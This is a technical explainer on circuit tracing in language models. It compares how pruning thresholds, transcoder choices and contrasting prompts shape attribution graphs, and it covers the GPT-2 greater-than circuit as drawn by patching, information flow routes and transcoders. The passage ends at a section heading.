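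The two kinds of graph led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". In the per-layer graph, features for forms of "sell" combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs, so general knowledge of grammar helps the model recall a memorised text. In the cross-layer graph, the main features connect almost directly to the first two layers, which looks like pure memorisation.

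The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering them negatively changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the model represents something general about verb lists, and the researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer graph. They say they don't know the model's true mechanism, so the cross-layer graph could still be right about this prompt. A commenter thought the transcoder might simply have missed one feature, and the researchers answered that the training objective encourages such omissions.

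Per-layer features are not a reliable reference either. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found many features that closely copy a single MLP neuron. Only these features matched the MLP's Jacobian well and tended to reappear when training started from different random weights. They make up about half of feature activations in late layers but are much rarer in early ones. The remaining features can represent recognisable concepts, including specific word pairs that no single neuron picks out. But a long per-layer chain can pass through features that would not appear in another training run.

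## How pruning thresholds change the graph

The drawn graph depends on the transcoder and on how much of the full graph the researchers prune. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of pruning with the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which should continue with "SG". They link to its attribution graph at four pruning thresholds.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
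|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The largest graph has almost nine times as many nodes as the smallest. The completeness score measures how much of the nodes' input comes from nodes still in the graph. Going from 27 to 55 nodes raises it by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04. The gains shrink steadily, so the scores show no natural cutoff for graph size.

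### Influence as a sum over paths

To decide what to remove, Ameisen and colleagues compute each node's influence on the output. They put the edge weights in a matrix with one row for each target and one column for each source. They take the absolute value of every weight and divide each row by its sum, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. An entry of the resulting matrix *A* is the share of a node's direct input that comes from one source. The matrix $A^2$ contains the products of shares along all paths with two edges, $A^3$ those with three edges, and so on. The graph has no loops, so the series ends, and its sum is

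$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Each entry of *B* is the summed strength of all paths from one node to another, and the row for the output token contains every node's influence on it. If the graph has several output tokens, a node's influence is the average across their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Like attention rollout, *B* sums the products along paths, but between features instead of token positions. The paths can differ in length because edges can skip layers.

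Suppose a graph has two features, F and G, and the output receives +3 from F and −1 from G. Their shares by absolute value are 0.75 and 0.25. F gets 80% of its input from the first token and 20% from an error node. G gets 40% of its input from F and 60% from the second token. All inputs to F and G are positive.

| Node | Calculation | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 | 0.85 |
| First token | 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.68 |
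| G | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error node | 0.85 × 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Second token | 0.25 × 0.6 | 0.15 |

G lowers the output's logit, but its influence would be the same if it raised the logit by the same amount. F supports the output directly and opposes it by activating G. With signs, F's two paths would sum to 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65, but with absolute values they sum to 0.85. The drawn edges still have signs, but these don't affect the ranking.

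Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative weights to zero instead. G would then have no influence, and F's influence would rise to 1. In the "DAG" graph, this would remove the strongest single input to "say DAG", which is the negative one from the feature for an "n" at the start of a word. Setting negative weights to zero ignores opposition, while the published pseudocode uses absolute values, which count opposition as if it were support.

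### Completeness and replacement scores

The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs. It takes the fraction that does not come from error nodes and averages this over all nodes, weighted by their influence. In the small graph, the output and G have no error input, and F's fraction is 0.8. If the output has a weight of 1, the completeness score is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.85 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 1}{1 + 0.85 + 0.25} = 0.92$$

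The replacement score, the share of influence that traces back to tokens, is 0.68 + 0.15 = 0.83 here. It is usually the lower of the two scores because it excludes the whole of any path that starts at an error node.

Pruned nodes count as errors too. At the default threshold, the graph for "SG" has a completeness score of 0.70, so about 30% of the influence-weighted input is missing. Some of it is MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce and some comes from features that fell below the cut-off, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

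### Keeping 80% of node influence and 98% of edge influence

The pruning algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues sorts the nodes by influence and keeps them from the top down while their running total is at most 80% of the sum. In the small graph, the influences sum to 2.10, because a path counts at every node it passes through. F and the first token account for 73% of this sum, and adding G would bring the total to 85%. The default threshold therefore removes G under the published pseudocode, which ranks tokens and error nodes together with features.

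The pruned graph has a single path, from the first token through F to the output, so a reader would not see that any feature opposed the answer. With a threshold of 0.9, G would reappear. The example also shows why "80% of the influence" doesn't mean 80% of the effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues describe the percentages as only a very rough guide to what pruning loses.

The algorithm then rescales the inputs of the remaining nodes and scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence. It keeps the strongest edges, up to 98% of the total score. These defaults typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500, though both reductions depend on the length of the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues say that their thresholds are arbitrary and that they chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping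 the graphs small enough to interpret.

For longer prompts, researchers sometimes compute only part of the attribution graph. They trace back from the most influential nodes found so far and stop after exploring a set number of nodes. Unexplored nodes count as errors in the meantime, so an early underestimate of a node's influence can exclude it before pruning begins.

The same threshold can also produce graphs of very different sizes. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models, applies an 80% rule to graphs for 51 image features and 35 text features. The pruned graphs had a median of 310 nodes for image features and 493 for text features, although the text graphs were smaller before pruning. Influence was concentrated in a few nodes in the image graphs and spread more evenly in the text graphs. A larger pruned graph doesn't necessarily come from a larger original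 graph or a more complicated computation.

### A fixed threshold at every node

Information flow routes use a local pruning rule, which compares each edge only with the others that enter the same node. Ferrando and Voita set the threshold to 0.04 for the graph they drew for "Mary", to 0.03 when they counted how often each head appeared in two tasks, and to 0.01 when they measured how active Llama 2's heads were in each layer. A head in a route at 0.01 may be absent at 0.04, so these results don't share one definition of an important head.

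Suppose a node has thirty equal inputs, each with a share of about 0.033. At a threshold of 0.04, all of them fail and the search stops at this node, even though it has found inputs that account for 100% of the total. At 0.03, all thirty pass. A cumulative rule that keeps 80% of the total would keep 24 of them, but since they are equal, which six it drops depends on how the software sorts ties.

By contrast, the local rule keeps long chains even when they contribute little to the output. If every node in a six-step chain gets half of its input from the node before it, all six edges easily pass the threshold, although the token at the start of the chain contributes only $0.5^6 \approx 1.6\%$ of the output node's input.

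The cumulative rule would remove the early part of the same chain. If the other half of each node's input comes from a separate error node, the influences along the chain are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and each chain node has an equally influential error node beside it. Keeping 80% of the total influence leaves only the two chain nodes nearest the output. Even at a threshold of 0.95, the remaining chain doesn't reach back to the token. A fixed local threshold therefore tends to remove inputs that are individually weak but numerous, while a cumulative threshold tends to remove the early steps of a long computation.

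*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces errors that language models make on realistic benchmarks, prunes edges with either a single threshold or a cumulative rule applied to each pair of layers separately. Treating the layers separately prevents those with larger values from displacing the rest. After pruning, the method discards every node that is no longer connected to the output. Removing one weak edge can therefore remove the branch behind it, including edges that passed the threshold.

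### Sparsity set before pruning

The size of the graph also depends on the transcoder chosen before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with between 300,000 and 10 million features for their 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest Haiku transcoder has an average of 235 active features per token, so an eight-token prompt would produce about 1,900 feature nodes before pruning, compared with about 700 in the 18-layer model.

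The sparsity penalty controls how many features are active. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues raised the penalty as the transcoder grew, because the number of active features would otherwise have risen too. They aimed for the low hundreds after looking at which settings gave interpretable graphs, so the need for readable graphs had influenced the features before any pruning.

A larger dictionary also divides concepts more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. This affects pruning because the algorithm ranks features one at a time. If ten features for the same word each have an influence of 0.02, all ten rank below a single feature with 0.03, even though their combined influence is 0.20.

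Zhuo and colleagues measured how the rule for choosing active features affects the scores. Over the same 100 prompts, their transcoder, which divides 360 active features freely among the layers, had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. A version with the same total but a separate limit for each layer scored 0.577 and 0.894. The differences are small, but they come from the transcoder's sparsity rule alone, so using the same pruning threshold is not enough to make graphs' scores comparable.

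Researchers have not settled whether the nodes have to be transcoder features. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed a model's own MLP neurons with weak activations set to zero. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits with neurons as nodes. The two results come from different comparisons, so they don't directly contradict each other. A graph of neurons would avoid the choice of dictionary size, but it would still need a pruning threshold.

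Inactive features don't appear in an attribution graph at any pruning threshold. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "can't answer" features in Haiku, which features for known people suppress. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the important fact may be that the "can't answer" features stayed off, but the graph has no nodes for them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

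After pruning, people remove more detail by grouping features into supernodes and drawing only the groups that seem interesting. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. The completeness scores in the table above therefore apply to the pruned graphs, not to simplified diagrams like the one for "DAG".

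*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically and scores the result. It keeps features up to a cumulative influence of 0.95 and combines them into supernodes, typically 30 to 50 per graph. Its versions of the completeness and replacement scores count only features that belong to a supernode. A researcher can therefore raise both scores by grouping more features, without changing the threshold or the transcoder.

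### How many edges survive a change of threshold

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, tested the thresholds directly on short factual prompts with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The method computes one attribution graph for a prompt and prunes it under many combinations of node and edge thresholds. It then records how often each edge survives. With *B* combinations and $E^{(b)}$ for the edges that remain under combination *b*, the stability of an edge *e* is

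$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\big[e \in E^{(b)}\big]$$

where the bracketed condition counts as 1 if the edge survives and 0 if it doesn't. An edge that survives every combination has a stability of 1.

One analysis compared three pruning settings, from strict (0.6 for nodes and 0.95 for edges) through the default to loose (0.9 and 0.99). Only 625 edges appeared in all three graphs, or 2.5% of the edges that appeared in any of them, which implies a total of about 25,000. Another 73% appeared in just one graph, which must be the loose one because each stricter graph is contained in the next looser one. The loose graph therefore has about 40 times as many edges as the strict one, although both come from the same run of the model.

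For the main test, Parekh crossed the thresholds so that some graphs had few nodes but many edges and others the reverse. The average overlap between two of the nine graphs was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. Overlap is the number of edges in both graphs divided by the number in either, so two graphs of 100 edges each that share 50 have an overlap of 0.33. The overlap is low partly because Parekh chose combinations that differ, but it still shows that researchers can use the same features and pruning algorithm and publish graphs with mostly different edges.

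Parekh proposes reporting a core of edges that survive every combination. Activation patching on 20 prompts partly supports this. Replacing the activations of the core's nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer shifted the output by 19.4 on the paper's scale, compared with 6.8 for an equal number of random nodes and 34.2 for all nodes from all the graphs. The core therefore contains important nodes, but patching them had 43% less effect than patching all the nodes. An edge's stability is also a poor substitute for an intervention, because its correlation with the estimated effect of ablating the edge was only 0.29.

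The choice of ranking matters most for small graphs. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) keeps a fixed number of transcoder features instead of a percentage. Its gradient-based rankings gave different results for small numbers of features but converged at around 400, which is far more than people usually want to read in a graph. Ranking features by ablating them one at a time worked badly beyond a certain size, because most single ablations had no effect and the features without an effect were ordered randomly. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B.

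Similar problems affect circuits found by patching. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) used a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to find a Llama model's circuit for choosing a later year. Overlap with the typical circuit fell to 0.086 when the method combined scores across examples differently and used a different replacement activation. A reader looking at the finished graph would probably never notice these settings.

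One way to choose a threshold is to test the circuit it produces. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does this for ACDC on two Pythia models. For each threshold, it measures the circuit's size, how closely its predictions match the model's, how well it performs the task, and how badly the model performs without it. It discards a threshold if another gives a smaller circuit that matches the model more closely. A person then chooses one of the remaining thresholds for each model. This makes the choice easier to defend, but different people could still trade off size and accuracy differently.

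A graph can also be small because the test used to prune it was too easy. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights into subcomponents and prunes them in two ways, for example to explain why the model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown." One method requires the graph to withstand ablations chosen to break it. The other has no such requirement and gives graphs with far fewer subcomponents, which often look interpretable. The paper describes these smaller graphs as unfaithful to the model because they fail under such ablations. Readability is therefore a poor reason to prefer one cut-off over another.

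### Models trained to be sparse

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, which leaves fewer connections to prune. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. An edge in the paper's graphs is a nonzero weight, and a node is a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head or the residual stream. The graphs don't use transcoders, so they have no error nodes.

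The researchers still need to find which parts of the model perform a given task. For each of 20 simple tasks, they learn a mask that removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the average loss on the task at 0.15. They fix each removed node at its average activation. The resulting circuits have about one sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The cut-off is now the target loss, and a stricter target gives a more accurate circuit with more edges. The algorithm also leaves some nodes that hardly matter, which the researchers remove by hand from the circuits they study closely.

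One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task uses two neurons to detect a quotation mark and its type, and an attention head to carry the type to the end of the string. It uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect these components to the rest of the model. Someone who knew nothing about the task might be able to find those 9 by inspection. The main components of a circuit for counting nested brackets have 283 edges, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

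In the bracket circuit, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a longer list should weaken the signal. As predicted, the full model closed one bracket on long nested lists where it should have closed two, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit describes something the model does. But the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results and presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not match the model's true computation, so sparse weights alone don't establish whether the pruning was right.

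*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains weights one at a time instead of starting from a task. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights are interpretable, far more than in dense models. This approach comes closest to avoiding a cut-off, because the zero weights are already set in the model. However, one weight can have different roles in many circuits, so explaining a particular answer still requires choosing which weights matter for it.

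Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and say that the approach is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. The sparse-attention method of Draye and colleagues is more practical because it starts from a trained model. Its closed gates remove links without a threshold, but how many gates close depends on how much loss the researchers allow. For OLMo-7B they allowed a loss of 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original model.

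Draye and colleagues also prune the sparse models, keeping enough heads or links to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Depending on the task, this takes 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than in the original models. Their analysis of attribution graphs starts from ten graphs that they had already pruned. Sparse attention greatly reduces the number of heads and links needed to meet a given cut-off, but the researchers still chose the cut-offs of 80% and 90%.

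*Circuit Condensation* (2026) repeatedly removes edges from a behaviour's circuit and trains the model to recover, until a controller stops the process. When the final circuit had 16 edges or fewer, this gradual approach kept an accuracy of 0.965. Cutting to the same number of edges in five stages gave 0.450, and cutting all at once gave 0.026, even with up to 2,000 training steps after each cut. For circuits with more than 200 edges, five stages did about as well as the gradual approach. The smallest circuits therefore depend on the order and pace of pruning as well as on the original model.

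## The greater-than task drawn by three methods

Comparing ways of drawing a graph requires a behaviour that several groups have traced in the same model, such as completing a range of years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on endings above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used path patching to find the circuit responsible. Ferrando and Voita later traced the task with information flow routes, and Dunefsky and colleagues with transcoder features.

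GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so the model can complete the second year with one token. Round years such as 1700 are single tokens, and Hanna and colleagues left them out. Their start years end in 02 to 98. With *s* for these last two digits and $p_y$ for the probability of the ending *y*, they measured performance as

$$\sum_{y > s} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

This probability difference is 1 if all the probability is on later years and −1 if none of it is. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. It assigns the highest probabilities to the first 15 to 20 years after the start year, and lower ones to the years after that.

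### Seven heads and four MLPs

Hanna and colleagues made the contrasting sentences by changing the start digits to 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 will favour years after 01 when it receives the changed sentence, which makes the answer worse. They then worked backwards from the logits, as Wang and colleagues had done for the name task, but patched the 12 MLPs as well as the 144 heads.

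MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9, counting both from 0) had the largest direct effects. MLP 9 relies on head 9.1, and MLP 8 relies on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. Each of these MLPs also relies on the ones below it.

The heads attend from the final position to the start digits. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix and found that the top token was the start year itself, "32". The comparison happens in the MLPs. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of all later years, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the first 50. MLP 8 works mainly through the other MLPs. Patching its indirect routes to the logits lowered performance by 39%, compared with 14% for its direct route.

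When everything outside the circuit received the 01 sentences, the model still had a probability difference of 72.7%, or 89.5% of the original by the paper's count. In the reverse test, only the circuit received the 01 sentences, and the probability difference was −36.6%. A model that treated every start year as 01 and spread its probability evenly over the endings 02 to 99 would average about zero. The difference is probably negative because GPT-2 gives more probability to years soon after the start year, and years soon after 01 are too early for most of the sentences.

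The same circuit is active when GPT-2 gives the wrong answer. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model again predicts numbers above 32. A graph of this circuit therefore describes a tendency to produce later years, which the model does not always restrict to sentences that call for a later year.

### Routes and features for the same task

As in the name task, Ferrando and Voita counted how often each head appeared in the routes. The heads from the patching circuit were among the most important, but many other heads were important too. The overlap supports both methods, though it is less surprising when so many heads are important. Because the routes treat each MLP as a single unit, they cannot show how an MLP compared two numbers.

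Dunefsky and colleagues studied MLP 10 with the slightly shorter prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". Their backward search gave high scores to transcoder features in this MLP, which earlier features activate through head 9.1. They then ran 100 prompts, one for each pair of start digits, and selected the MLP 10 features whose activations varied the most.

Dunefsky and colleagues looked for tokens that can activate these features by following the connections through head 9.1 back to features of the first MLP. They then matched those features to tokens, as they had for the surname feature. Two-digit numbers were among the best matches, although they make up only 100 of the vocabulary's more than 50,000 tokens. The result held when they used the weights alone, so these connections are not specific to one sentence. The MLP 10 features respond to start years in certain ranges and raise the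 logits of the years that follow.

| | Patching circuit | Information flow routes | Transcoder circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Heads and MLPs | Token vectors after each block | Features, linked directly or through heads |
| Score of an edge or path | Change in the answer when the path carries 01 | Share of the sum at the next node | Linear effect on a later feature |
| Heads | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11, 9.1 | Heads from the patching circuit and many others | Mainly 9.1 |
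| Where the comparison happens | MLPs 9 to 11 | Not shown | Features in MLP 10, the only MLP studied closely |

The patching and transcoder circuits both include head 9.1 and MLP 10. This is good evidence that these components matter for the task, because the two methods work differently. Patching replaced activations, while the transcoder method multiplied feature activations by trained weights.

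### What an attention-only graph could contain

Attention rollout and maximum flow would have to build their graphs from attention patterns. Hanna and colleagues published patterns for heads in the circuit that show strong attention from the final position to the start digits. A graph built from attention alone could therefore include edges between these positions in layers 5 to 9, where the circuit's heads are.

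The edges could have little weight. If head 9.1 gave all its attention to the start digits and the other 11 heads in its layer gave them none, the average over heads would be 0.08. Adding the residual term as Abnar and Zuidema do would halve that to 0.04.

Such a graph could correctly show that "32" is an important input. But it would have no nodes for the MLPs that do the comparison, so it would fit a model that repeats "32" as well as one that produces a larger number. The heads' output favours "32", which would seem to support the wrong interpretation, that the model repeats the number.

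Unlike a list of heads, the patterns show that head 7.10's attention to the start digits varies with the year and is rather low for 01. When Hanna and colleagues replaced the inputs to the heads' queries and keys with those from the 01 sentences, performance fell by 15% relative to their original circuit. The 01 contrast therefore changes where the heads attend as well as the number they carry, although the number matters far more.

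### The dispute over 01 and 00

Ferrando and Voita repeated their count on the 01 sentences and found almost no change. Every head that was important for the original sentences was still important. They say this contradicts Hanna and colleagues but is to be expected, because the model still has to compare numbers to continue from 1701, where an ending of 00, for example, would be wrong.

They then tried 00 as the start digits, and the heads associated with the greater-than task became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on which template the researcher chooses.

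The 01 result is consistent with the patching circuit, however. In an appendix on applying their method to other tasks, Hanna and colleagues recommend a contrasting input that belongs to the same kind of task but has a different answer, so that both inputs activate the same circuit. Their design therefore requires heads to stay active on the 01 sentences. Patching detects these heads because they carry "01" instead of "32". Counting active heads misses that change, as it did for the previous-token heads in the name task.

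The count could also miss the weaker attention to 01, because a head counts if it has even one edge above the threshold, regardless of which position that edge comes from or how far above the threshold it is.

The 00 result is harder to interpret. By the measure Hanna and colleagues use, a start year of 1701 rules out two of the 100 endings, 00 and 01, and 1700 rules out only 00. If continuing from 1701 requires a comparison, so does continuing from 1700, and it is hard to see why the heads should matter much less for 1700.

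Tokenization could explain the difference. GPT-2's tokenizer normally encodes 1700 as one token, which leaves no separate "00" for the heads to attend to. Splitting it by hand into "17" and "00" would produce a pair of tokens that doesn't normally occur in the model's input. Either way, the prompt changes in more than the number. This explanation is untested, but the drop can't show that the heads are specific to comparing numbers until it is ruled out.

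Ferrando and Voita also used routes for both contrasts. They showed that the difference between two sets of route frequencies depends on the contrast, but they did not compare two patching circuits. A direct way to check for fragility would be to patch with 01, 02 and 03 in turn and see whether the circuit stays the same, since all three test nearly the same thing.

The more general reply is that the contrast defines the question an experiment answers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example from the name task. If the contrasting prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it produces the right name at all. On this view, two contrasts can give two correct circuits. Ferrando and Voita are still right that the choice affects the result, so a patching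 circuit is hard to interpret unless its contrast is reported.

### A contrast that hides necessary heads

In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used both path patching and information flow routes to compare English and Chinese. They chose information flow routes because the method needs no contrasting prompt, but they list as a disadvantage that it tends to find larger circuits and more generic components.

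In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, Zhang and colleagues counted how often each head appeared in the routes for 50 English and 50 Chinese versions of the name task. The two sets of frequencies had a correlation of 0.72. The correlation between the English name task and an unrelated English task was still 0.48. Many of the heads shared by these two English tasks were also active in the Chinese name task, which suggests that these heads do something generic, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this quantitatively. Path patching and the routes both supported the conclusion that the model uses nearly the same circuit for the name task in both languages.

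In the unrelated task, the model must supply a past-tense verb, as in "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked." Zhang and colleagues studied this task in Qwen2-0.5B-instruct. They used path patching, with present and past tense as the contrast, and identified heads 19.4 and 19.5, which favour past-tense words in general. Removing these heads hardly changed the correct English verb's rank among possible next tokens, but present-tense forms, which the heads suppress, rose by an average of 83 places.

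The contrast did not show how the model chooses the particular verb, because both prompts require the same verb. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored each head by how much it promoted the group of verbs, and found that heads 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 copy the verb. Removing these three heads lowered the rank of the correct past-tense verb by an average of 142 places in English, and lowered the rank of verbs in Chinese by 202. Head 21.3 was also often active in the routes for both languages.

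This case supports the criticism of patching better than the 00 prompt does. The copying heads are necessary for the answer, but a contrast based on tense cancels them out. A contrast between two different verbs would probably have revealed them, so the mistake is treating one contrast as a complete account of the task. In Chinese, the verb has the same form in the present and the past, so a contrast based on tense isn't available, but information flow routes can still trace the prediction.

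### Ten neurons or a few features

The accounts of MLP 10 also differ in their units. Hanna and colleagues patched each of its 3,072 neurons and found that most had almost no effect. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because the right pattern of logits depends on the start year and each neuron adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activation. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of the comparison, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one.

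A transcoder feature has the same limitation, because its output is also a fixed vector scaled by its activation. Suppose one feature is active for start years ending in 30 to 39 and raises the logits of endings from 40 to 99. It can make years that are too early less likely, but it cannot put the cutoff at 32 for one sentence and at 37 for the next. Setting the cutoff that precisely takes several features with overlapping ranges.

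Dunefsky and colleagues compared features with neurons by ranking both by how much their activations varied, keeping the top *k* of each and setting the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features gave a higher probability difference. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, while matching this took many more neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raises the logits of all the years by similar amounts, sharply reduced performance.

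They suggest that this flat pattern explains the drop. But adding the same amount to every year's logit would leave the years' relative probabilities unchanged. Something else must contribute, perhaps the feature's effect on the normalisation divisor. The drop also shows that variance is an imperfect measure of importance.

This ranking may put the neurons at a disadvantage, because a neuron can vary a great deal without affecting this task. Hanna and colleagues chose their ten neurons by their effect on the answer. Probability difference is also a lenient measure for features that cover a range of years. A model that put all its probability on 40 to 99 would get a perfect score for 1732 even though it never predicted 33. The features probably give a shorter description of MLP 10, but the comparison doesn't show how much shorter. It also doesn't contradict the neuron account, because a sum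 over neurons and a sum over features can approximate the same output.

### What MLP 10 reads

The results may really conflict on the inputs to MLP 10. In the patching experiments, MLP 10 relied mostly on MLPs 8 and 9, and head 9.1 affected the answer through MLP 9 and directly through the logits. In the transcoder circuit, head 9.1 activates the MLP 10 features with content from the first MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues say their result corroborates the earlier one, which is true of the components but less clear for the edges.

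Both sets of edges could exist, since every later MLP can receive head 9.1's output. The two papers also used different prompts, and Dunefsky and colleagues concentrated on links through this one head. But if the graphs are meant to rank the inputs to MLP 10, they suggest different main sources. Resolving this would require patching the routes from head 9.1 and from MLPs 8 and 9 into the same MLP 10 features, on a single set of prompts.

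### Information flow routes in a benchmark

*MIB* compares methods over several tasks and models, but the greater-than task isn't among them. It includes the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. To score a circuit *C* taken from a model *N*, Mueller and colleagues replace all activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting prompt and calculate

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

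Here *m* is the difference between the logits of the original prompt's answer and the contrasting prompt's answer, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. A circuit that fully preserves the preference has an *f* of 1. They calculate *f* for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and measure the area between the resulting curve and 1, where a smaller area is better. This way, the result doesn't depend on a single threshold.

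The last column of the table comes from a separate test on a small model trained to implement a known circuit for the name task. It shows how well each method ranks the edges in that circuit above the others, and higher scores are better. Edge attribution patching (EAP) appears twice because it was tested with two kinds of replacement activations, averages and those from the contrasting prompt.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Gemma 2 2B | Names, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Known circuit |
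|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| EAP, contrasting prompt | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

Information flow routes beat random edges in eight of the 11 combinations of task and model, and did worse in the other three. They performed far worse than the best method in all 11.

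The test favours methods that use the contrasting prompt, because it evaluates circuits with the same kind of prompt. This advantage accounts for much of the gap between edge attribution patching and the routes on GPT-2. Edge attribution patching gets 0.03 with the contrasting prompt but 0.29 with average activations, which is much nearer to the routes' 0.42. The advantage doesn't explain the result for names in Llama, where edge attribution patching gets 0.04 with average activations and the routes get 0.83. There, the edges with the largest contributions preserve the answer poorly. This conflicts with the claim that routes contain what was important for a prediction, if "important" means that the prediction depends on it.

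Part of the result may come from how Mueller and colleagues adapted the method. Their nodes are heads and MLPs instead of token vectors, and the scores of the edges into each node sum to 1, so they couldn't rank all the edges in one list. Instead, they started each circuit at the logits and repeatedly added the highest-scored edge connected to it. This may favour early layers, where nodes have fewer inputs and so higher average scores. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP has 13 inputs with an average score of 0.08, while the logits have 157 with an average of 0.006.

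The routes do better when judged against the known circuit, scoring 0.71, about the same as edge attribution patching with the contrasting prompt. Patching every edge exactly scores only 0.28, worse than random. One small model is limited evidence, but it shows that a method's rank can depend on whether methods are tested on finding the right edges or on finding a circuit that preserves the answer.

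In a later competition based on the benchmark, the most effective approaches included combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

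## Whether perturbing the model confirms the drawn paths

*MIB* scores a whole circuit by how well it preserves an answer. A drawn path implies the more specific prediction that weakening its first node will weaken the second, then the third, and finally the answer. An attribution graph is exact for the local replacement model, but only an experiment can show whether the original model responds the same way.

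Matching outputs don't confirm the drawn paths, as the toy transcoders showed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that researchers consider a cross-layer transcoder faithful if its outputs match the original model's. That is only partly true of Ameisen and colleagues, who also changed internal activations and compared the effects with their graphs. They did this for single prompts, as with "DAG", and in three broader tests.

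### Constrained patching

Removing a cross-layer feature is harder than removing a neuron, because the feature writes to several layers. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the MLP output in layer 2 and another 2 in layer 3, and in the original model the second addition happens only because of the first. If we subtract 2 in layer 2 during a run, the layer-3 MLP no longer adds anything. Subtracting 2 again in layer 3 leaves −2 where there should be 0, because we have removed the layer-3 addition twice.

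Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, the procedure they used on "DAG". It computes the changed MLP outputs in advance from an unperturbed run, so layer 3 in the example gets 2 − 2 = 0.

The disadvantage is that nothing inside the patched range can respond. A range covering the whole model would fix every MLP output and test nothing, while a short range leaves out what the feature writes to later layers. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features within the range so they can respond. However, it relies on the replacement model for those responses, and errors build up as it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

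### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

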